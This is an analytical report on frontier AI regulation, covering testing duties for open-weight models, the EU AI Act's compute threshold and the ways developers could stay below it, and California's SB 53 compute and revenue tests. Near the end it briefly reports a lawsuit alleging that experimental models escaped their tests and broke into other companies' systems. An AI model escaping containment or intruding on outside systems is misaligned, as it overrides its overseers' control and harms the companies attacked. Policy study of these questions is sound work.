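Moonshot's cuts show how much the assessment of a release depends on which model it is compared with. The company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test from 90.5%, which would have put it ahead of DeepSeek's model, to 81%, slightly behind. By that standard the release added nothing, even though it scored almost 48 percentage points higher than Moonshot's own previous open model. If DeepSeek's model had scored 50%, the same standard would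 have required far deeper cuts.

Models with equal test scores can also pose different levels of danger, because some are easier to use. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A would-be attacker without special equipment might get more help from a weaker chatbot they can use in a web browser. This difference matters less if hosting companies offer the open model cheaply and without filters. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect added risk in ways their scores don't measure.

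Wallace and colleagues gave added risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing weights. But irreversibility is at least as good a reason to track absolute risk, since each open release permanently raises the baseline against which the next developer measures added risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to High or Critical levels, and recommend considering absolute risk too. Added risk is useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth adopting, but a threshold based on it alone can rise indefinitely.

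### Should frameworks exempt open models?

Some policymakers favour lighter rules for open models, and the American testing framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes them. There are good arguments for this. Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let businesses run it on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. They also give customers an alternative to a handful of closed developers. Most universities and small companies could not afford a test on the scale of OpenAI's, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

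Meta adds that outsiders can inspect open models, which should improve the science of evaluating risk. For example, Maier pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its launch figures until the company released the weights. But once the weights are out, the developer cannot withdraw the model. A closed developer can give selected evaluators deep access before release, while their findings can still change the decision to release the model.

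The competition argument is weaker because concern about open weights extends beyond the closed American developers who would profit from restrictions on their rivals. China, whose companies make many of the leading open models, has similar concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a framework from the country's most influential AI standards body showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

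It makes sense to exempt open models from duties that nobody could carry out, such as monitoring every user. Exempting them from testing is much harder to defend, because testing is their main remaining safeguard. The cost to small developers justifies a cheap first check for models well below the frontier, but not an exemption for a model like K3.1 Pro. Developers can still release open weights under a duty to test. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, judged the result acceptable, and released the model.

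## The European Union's compute threshold and its voluntary code

The European Union legally requires developers to test the largest general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Its AI Act uses a compute threshold to determine which models this requirement covers, and developers can sign a voluntary code that describes how to comply. Because legislators drew the coverage boundary, a developer that refuses to sign the code must still test its covered models.

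### The threshold and the Code

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Seoul pledge uses nearly the same definition. But the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it.

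According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Developers reserve computing power before they start training, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. They must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but only for models below the threshold.

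The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of that amount.

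The voluntary part is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter depends on the threshold, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory with such a model promises to write a "Safety and Security Framework", similar to the frameworks that companies had already published. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the developer must state in it, among other things, who oversees risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective.

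Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. Mistral had failed to publish the framework it promised at Seoul. By signing the Code, it again promised a framework for any covered model, under a regulator that can impose fines.

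However, signing the code does not prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that only official European standards give developers a legal presumption that they comply. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It can therefore cover Moonshot AI or DeepSeek even if they don't sign the voluntary code. A developer can avoid the rules by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company takes on the duties, although it did not train the model and may know little about how it works.

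A model above the threshold is only presumed to be among the most advanced, so its developer can argue that it is not. The developer must supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides, and it cannot use its safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as equally capable or influential, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

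Some dangerous models could still avoid coverage. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so a developer might get an exemption for a dangerous model because its rivals had better ones. The Seoul definition has the same weakness. The Commission also cannot designate models that are not general-purpose. It gives models trained only for chess or weather forecasting as examples, even if they were trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model trained only on virus genomes would probably be excluded too.

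### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of these come from running the model forwards to make a prediction, and four from working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters. The formula is therefore:

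training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only the active parameters. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold, but well below the 10^26 threshold in some American state laws.

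Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their maximum speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. If a developer ran 10,000 chips for 84 days, each at 50% of a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the total would again be about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the two methods gave very different answers, a regulator would have reason to ask questions.

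The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.15 × 10^25. This margin matters only for models close to the threshold, whereas disputed choices about what to count can change the total severalfold.

### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives largely the same reasons as Heim and Koessler for using compute, mainly that developers can measure it early and that it tends to rise with capability. Heim worked on both papers. The study concludes that every other measure available before deployment is worse.

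Compute is linked to capability through "scaling laws", regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses one in which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%. By the same law, ten times the compute would reduce it by about 29%. Compute is therefore a good guide to differences between models built in the same way.

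Developers have changed how they build AI models. Erben, Negele and colleagues point to reasoning models, training data generated by other models, and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. According to Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), reasoning models do as well on some benchmarks as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. On those benchmarks, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would match an ordinary one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the ordinary model would exceed the EU threshold.

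Frequent updates are another difficulty because they make it hard to tell when a developer has made a new model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model. Under this rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by giving K3 much more post-training, would count as the same model as K3. Moonshot would have to count K3's compute and keep assessing the model's risks as it changed.

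### Pressure to raise the threshold

At the end of 2024, about 20 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. Both counts are now far too low. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

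France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

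The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The rules for models above 10^25 FLOP had been in force since August 2025, so the threshold appears to still be in place.

Raising the threshold would save money on testing the many models that exceed 10^25 FLOP but are no longer near the frontier. But better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and a higher threshold would miss more of them. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would exclude the 400-billion-parameter model above, even though it would be just as capable.

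### What to include in the total

The Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The exceptions to this rule matter a great deal for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

Suppose the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model above, and it generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter because the model only runs forwards. The student has 50 billion active parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens in all. The other amounts in the table are invented.

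| Computing | Amount (FLOP) | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the private data | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests | 1 × 10^24 | No |

The official total is 6.1 × 10^24, below the threshold. If everything counted, it would be 4.6 × 10^25, more than seven times as much.

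Leaving out safety tests is sensible. If they counted, a developer slightly below the threshold would have a reason to test less.

The Commission does not count compute spent on failed experiments whose results the developer discards, since these contribute to the model only through what staff learned. It would be strange to treat a model as more dangerous because its developer made more mistakes. But the developer decides which compute was experimental, and an outsider who knew only how many chips the company had used could not check.

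The Commission counts all the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If the developer in the example kept only one token in ten, the teacher would have to generate 20 trillion tokens, which would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pass the threshold on its own. Compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. This gives a developer near the threshold a small incentive to publish its synthetic data, which would also help other companies copy the teacher's abilities.

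The compute used to train the teacher is the largest item, and there are reasonable arguments for and against counting it. A company that trains a student on a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used. A single teacher can also have hundreds of students, many of them harmless models for phones, and counting the teacher's compute would cover them all. But a student gets much of its ability from its teacher, so excluding that compute is hard to square with the Commission's general rule.

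Before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that regulators either cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^24 in the EU. Either rule would cover the student in the example. The lower threshold seems better because it would still leave out very small students.

### Further training, in one company or two

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to stay below a compute threshold, the simplest of which is to train an existing model further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later trains it for another 5 × 10^24. Each amount is below the EU threshold if counted separately, but the total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP is above it.

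The EU counts a model's initial training and later training together if the same developer does both, so the developer gains nothing by declaring the first run finished. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations but did not make clear whether later training counted towards it.

If a different company does the later training, the Commission usually treats that company as the developer of a new model only if its training used more than a third of the original compute. In this example the company used 56% (5 ÷ 9), so it would take on a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, the total also includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on. That brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, so the new model would presumably be covered.

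Now suppose the second company uses only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 28% of the compute used to train the original model. Training the finished model took 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the threshold. But the first company's model was below it, and the second company did not use enough compute to count as a developer. Unless the Commission steps in, neither company has to test the model for systemic risks.

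| Who does the later training | Later training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Another company | 5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | Presumably |
| Another company | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^25 | Probably not |

The gap could also grow if several companies modified a model in turn. If four companies each added slightly less than a third to the compute of the model they received, they would roughly triple the original compute, since (4/3)^4 ≈ 3.2. None of them would count as a developer if the Commission compared the compute each added with that of the model it started from. The one-third rule is only indicative, though, so the Commission could treat a suspicious chain of modifications differently.

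Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting later training at 15% of the original compute because, under their scaling law, 14.4% is the smallest increase that produces a statistically clear improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1%, so the lower limit would affect few companies, but it would cover the one that added 28%. Any rule based on shares of compute would still miss some improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

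If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP before it counted as a developer if it knew that figure, but only about 3 × 10^22, roughly a hundredth as much, if it had to use the fixed limit. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to press developers for compute figures.

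### Distillation and expansion

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, though the individual results they cite vary widely. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, while a small model, MiniMA, learned from one of Meta's Llama models with 50 times less. They also found savings of around ten times in reinforcement learning, where a new model can learn from one that has already mastered a task. Most of this evidence comes from small research models, so the savings for frontier models could be quite different.

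A developer could use distillation to avoid the threshold by training a powerful teacher model and selling only a student that stays below 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "incognito". The rules might still cover the teacher, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to one of the company's products or services. Producing training data for a commercial model could count as such a process, but the Commission's list of examples does not mention it.

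Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger one. The larger model learns faster because part of it has already been trained. Studies that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed found savings of 20% to 76% compared with training from scratch.

Counting all the compute does not solve this problem. If training a model from scratch would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and expansion halves that, the developer uses only 9 × 10^24, including the training of the smaller model. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^24 FLOP or even 2 × 10^24 in the EU. But a regulator that lowered the threshold for every technique that saves compute would need to keep updating its list of techniques and depend on developers to report which ones they used.

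### More compute at the time of use

A developer can also train a model with less compute and use more for inference, when the model responds to requests, for example by having it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. The EU threshold does not count inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, inference can make up for an even larger reduction, but this takes at least 100,000 times the usual inference compute.

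One proposal is to convert a model's extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add that to its total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal inference compute would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. This would be hard to apply because the amount of inference depends on how people use the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can let it reason for as long as they can afford, regardless of how much inference compute its developer reported.

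Ruiloba Portilla studied the same trade-off in August 2026 as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has proposed an international halt to superintelligence development, including a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This plan would fail if inference could easily replace training.

The analysis compared the benchmark scores of many models with their training compute and the number of tokens they used to answer. It found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). In the main example, the increase was smaller, at about 14 times (1.2 orders of magnitude). Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the advanced science test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

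Extra inference also stopped improving scores after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every level of inference. Some of this advantage may come from newer models' better training methods rather than their additional compute. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which came out on the same day, showed a similar pattern. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every test. Each extra token also helped it about five times as much as it helped the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests.

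Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds remain workable but that regulators should account for the extra ability models gain from inference. The limit on that gain may also be rising, since newer models can usually benefit from more tokens before their scores level off.

A greater concern in the analysis is that developers could use long reasoning to produce excellent training data, train a better model of the same size on it, and repeat the process. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies are doing this. The EU's accounting rules partly address the problem by counting the compute used to generate private data towards the threshold.

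Cost makes heavy inference unattractive for a popular product. Suppose a developer saves $90 million by training a smaller model, but each answer then costs 3 cents more (both figures are invented). The extra cost cancels the saving after 3 billion answers, which a leading chatbot could reach quickly. But an attacker who needs 1,000 answers pays only $30 extra. Cost is therefore a reason to expect that developers won't avoid the threshold this way, but a weaker reason to expect that models below it are safe.

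### Has anyone avoided the threshold on purpose?

The evidence on all four routes is about what developers could do. Pistillo and Villalobos do not name a developer that has used any of these routes to stay below a threshold, and neither does Ruiloba Portilla.

Developers also have commercial reasons to use these techniques. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. This is probably because small models are cheaper to run. A developer that distils a large model into one below the 10^25 threshold may only want to lower its prices.

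If developers were deliberately avoiding the threshold, there might be many models slightly below it and few slightly above it. Outsiders would struggle to see this pattern, because many developers don't publish their training compute, and developers have to notify the Commission only about models that pass the threshold. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that avoidance is rare.

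Companies differ in how much they would gain from keeping a model's training compute below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The leading developers would have to give up a great deal of capability, and most of them have promised to test their models anyway. A smaller company whose next model would only just pass the threshold has a stronger incentive to stay below it. The French and German push for a higher threshold suggests that some companies find the duties burdensome, but those companies may still comply.

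### Compute as a first filter

Erben, Negele and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but still defend the threshold as a way to decide which models to examine more closely. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to mark a particular level of danger. Some errors are acceptable in a first filter if someone corrects them afterwards. In the EU, a developer can contest the classification of a harmless model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous one that the threshold missed.

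The routes below the threshold weaken this defence less than one might expect from their number, because most of them start from a capable model that somebody has already trained, often one above the threshold. A developer building a frontier model from scratch still needs a very large amount of compute, so it is easy to identify in advance. The filter is much less reliable for companies that build on other people's models, which is also where the EU's rules on teachers and modifiers leave the largest gaps.

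A fixed threshold of 10^25 is also becoming a poor way to find the top 10 to 20 models. It covered about 20 at the end of 2024 but would cover well over 100 by 2028 if the forecast is right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the work manageable for regulators, but it would share the weakness of the Seoul definition.

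## California's test of compute and revenue

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets almost no standards for what they must promise. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law's coverage boundary therefore determines which developers' voluntary promises California can enforce.

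### Two tests and two sets of duties

The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Only a few models had passed the compute test when the law was new.

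An analysis of the nearly final bill by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out the difference:

| | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them |
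| Risks from internal use | No regular report | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on safety | The same, plus an anonymous channel inside the company |
| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Penalty clause does not apply | Applies |

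The lighter report does not have to say anything about danger. A developer below the revenue threshold could comply by publishing a page of product information, but it must not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out largely unsupervised, or loss of control. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". For dangerous information, this avoids a weakness of the voluntary frameworks, under which Google and Amazon can arguably treat a rival's open-weight model as a reason to worry less about their own.

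The law is weaker on updates. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a company that ignores small improvements can keep doing so.

### How the boundary moved in the legislature

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which SB 53 was meant to put into practice.

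The bill changed considerably between the July hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and the September version:

| | Bill before the July hearing | Committee's July amendments | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Any that had trained a model above 10^26 operations | Also needed revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
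| Which of their models | All foundation models, unless the developer explained why some posed no material catastrophic risk | No change | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Who could update the test | The attorney general, by regulation | No change | The legislature, after an annual report from the Department of Technology |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |

The committee added the $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. The later increase to $500 million was one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents. A company whose revenue triples every year takes about 18 months to grow from $100 million to $500 million, so the higher threshold can exempt a fast-growing developer for several generations of models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had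 weakened the bill.

The change in which models are covered may matter more. Under the July version of the bill, training one very large model would have brought a developer's smaller models under the law as well. The developer could have excluded some of them, but it would have had to publish how it did so. OpenAI, for example, would have had to explain its criteria for excluding a model like GPT-4.1. Under the final law, a distilled model that stays below 10^26 operations is not covered, even if its teacher is, and the developer does not have to explain why.

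Removing the attorney general's power to update the boundary made updates slower. The Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and legislators must then pass a bill. But the July version also required new legislation to add developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. It would not have let the attorney general address the small, dangerous models Newsom had warned about either.

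### Does the revenue line make sense?

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. It also argued that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the law's "clear and narrow scope" but thought the definition of a frontier model could be better.

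The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted the law to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who had advised against company-size tests. Without the revenue threshold, large companies' smaller rivals would have faced the same costs, which may have made the argument more attractive to some of the groups' members.

California's design addresses only half of that objection. The compute test excludes a supermarket chain experimenting with AI, however large its revenue. But a small company with a powerful model is still exempt from most duties, because they apply only to companies that meet both tests.

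The compute test also exempts most companies that the revenue line was meant to protect. The chip used in the earlier EU example performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour at half its maximum speed. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 56 million chip-hours and cost about $112 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A developer that can pay this can probably afford to write a safety framework. The revenue line will be easier to justify if the cost of such a run falls to, say, $5 million.

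Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies at least as much to SB 53, since the compute threshold is the same and small, specialised models remain outside it. The best defence of the governor's change of position is that SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model burdens its developer less than it would have under SB 1047. That defence doesn't address the dangerous models that the law leaves uncovered.

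### Four kinds of developer

The table assumes that each developer has trained a model above the compute threshold. The dollar amounts are invented.

| Developer | Does it pass the revenue test? | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large company with many products | Yes | Full |
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales | No | Lighter |
| Foreign start-up that publishes its weights and has $200 million in sales | No | Lighter |
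| Subsidiary with no sales, owned by a large company | Yes, through its parent | Full |

For a company like Google or Meta, all revenue counts, including advertising. Its models below the compute threshold remain outside the law.

The clearest gap in the test concerns a laboratory without sales, such as one that plans to build the most powerful AI it can before selling anything. Money from investors is not revenue, so the laboratory could spend billions on training without having to publish a framework. If it only used its models internally, it would not have to publish even the basic product information, because that duty begins when it makes a model available to someone else. It would still have to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it would have fewer duties than a company selling a chatbot.

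The revenue test also takes effect late. If the laboratory started selling a model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The compute test can apply as soon as a developer starts a training run.

It is harder to say which foreign developers the test covers. The definition of a frontier developer has no exception for companies outside the United States, but an efficient open-weight model may stay below the compute threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, which exceeds the EU threshold but is only an eighth of California's. Giving models away also tends to reduce revenue. Alibaba would meet the revenue test because of its online shopping business, while a start-up with an equally dangerous model might not. California would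 also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from avoiding the law by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. It is less clear who counts as an affiliate. The law firm Steptoe writes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. A laboratory with no revenue would then have the full duties if one technology giant held a large enough stake, but not if the same money came from twenty small funds. Discovery Loop, the start-up that Jeff Dean founded with computing resources from Google's parent company, could be a difficult case, since supplying computing power does not by itself make one company an affiliate of another.

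The law combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the law, read literally, might not cover two companies that each supplied 6 × 10^25 operations for the same model. A court might well reject such an obvious attempt to avoid the law. The same wording probably also excludes a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, whereas the EU treats a large enough modification as a new model.

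### Tests in other states

Few companies would give up $100 million in sales to avoid publishing a framework, so a revenue test is hard to manipulate. Its main fault is that it leaves out well-funded developers with little revenue, which a spending test would include.

| State measure | Test for the main duties | Notable difference from SB 53 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
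| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Michigan bill | Developer's spending | No revenue line | Proposed |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the maximum is now $1 million, as in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the states' stricter proposals mostly failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became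 law.

Spending tests can miss capable models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1.50, the $112 million training run would cost $84 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model, although it would be just as capable. Legislators can adjust a spending threshold for falling prices, but they would also need a rule for computing power that an investor supplies free or at a discount.

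### The incentive to promise less

A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Two developers might test their updates equally carefully, but one promises an outside test within 30 days of every update and the other promises outside tests "as appropriate". If neither gets an outside test within 30 days of an update, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

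The fine alone creates only a small incentive. If a framework contained 40 precise promises and the developer had a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, it would break two a year on average and owe at most $2 million for them, which is no more than 0.4% of a large frontier developer's revenue. A lawsuit, a public finding of dishonesty or the loss of a government contract could cost far more. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to remove precise deadlines, even from promises the safety staff expect to keep.

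The final bill requires less precision than the July draft. The draft required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", while the September version requires them to describe how they approach each of ten subjects, including capability thresholds, internal use and security. A company must address every subject but can say little about each. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a company weakens its framework, but the company doesn't need the state to accept its reasons.

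Companies could also separate their legal promises from others, as OpenAI has done for EU law. In California, a developer could publish a thin document as its official framework and put stricter commitments in a policy it calls voluntary. SB 53 limits this tactic by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and abandoning a voluntary promise later does not necessarily make the original statement false.

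The frameworks companies revised in 2026 offer mixed evidence that any of this is happening. Anthropic narrowed its clause on internal models between February and July, which fits the incentive but could also reflect a wish to avoid repetitive reports. Meta's April framework is contrary evidence, since it promises public reports on widely released frontier models and its compute threshold is almost exactly California's. OpenAI could keep the benefit of ambiguity without revising its framework, and it was still using the 2025 version months after the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. In all these cases, the law's effect can't be separated from the effects of competition or of what the companies had learned about their models.

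More enforcement would strengthen the incentive. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported in December that Attorney General Rob Bonta was monitoring compliance with SB 53. Bonta had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor tests in which experimental models escaped and broke into other companies' systems. It is unclear whether that lawsuit relies on SB 53.

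### Proposals to redraw the boundary

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, advises California to treat which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be as important early design choices. It argues that these choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The study sees SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The exemption for laboratories without revenue works against that purpose, because the state learns least about developers whose models nobody outside can use.

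Eight days later, the state published recommendations that would reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A company could still promise little beyond the baseline, but it could no longer lower its legal duties below it by rewriting its framework. Applying every standard to every developer would be expensive, however, so the state would probably still need a boundary between developers that get a basic check and those that get the full set of tests. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra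 Pledges January Action*, 2026).

On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that would set different coverage boundaries. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI that builds better AI. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest" but did not name them.

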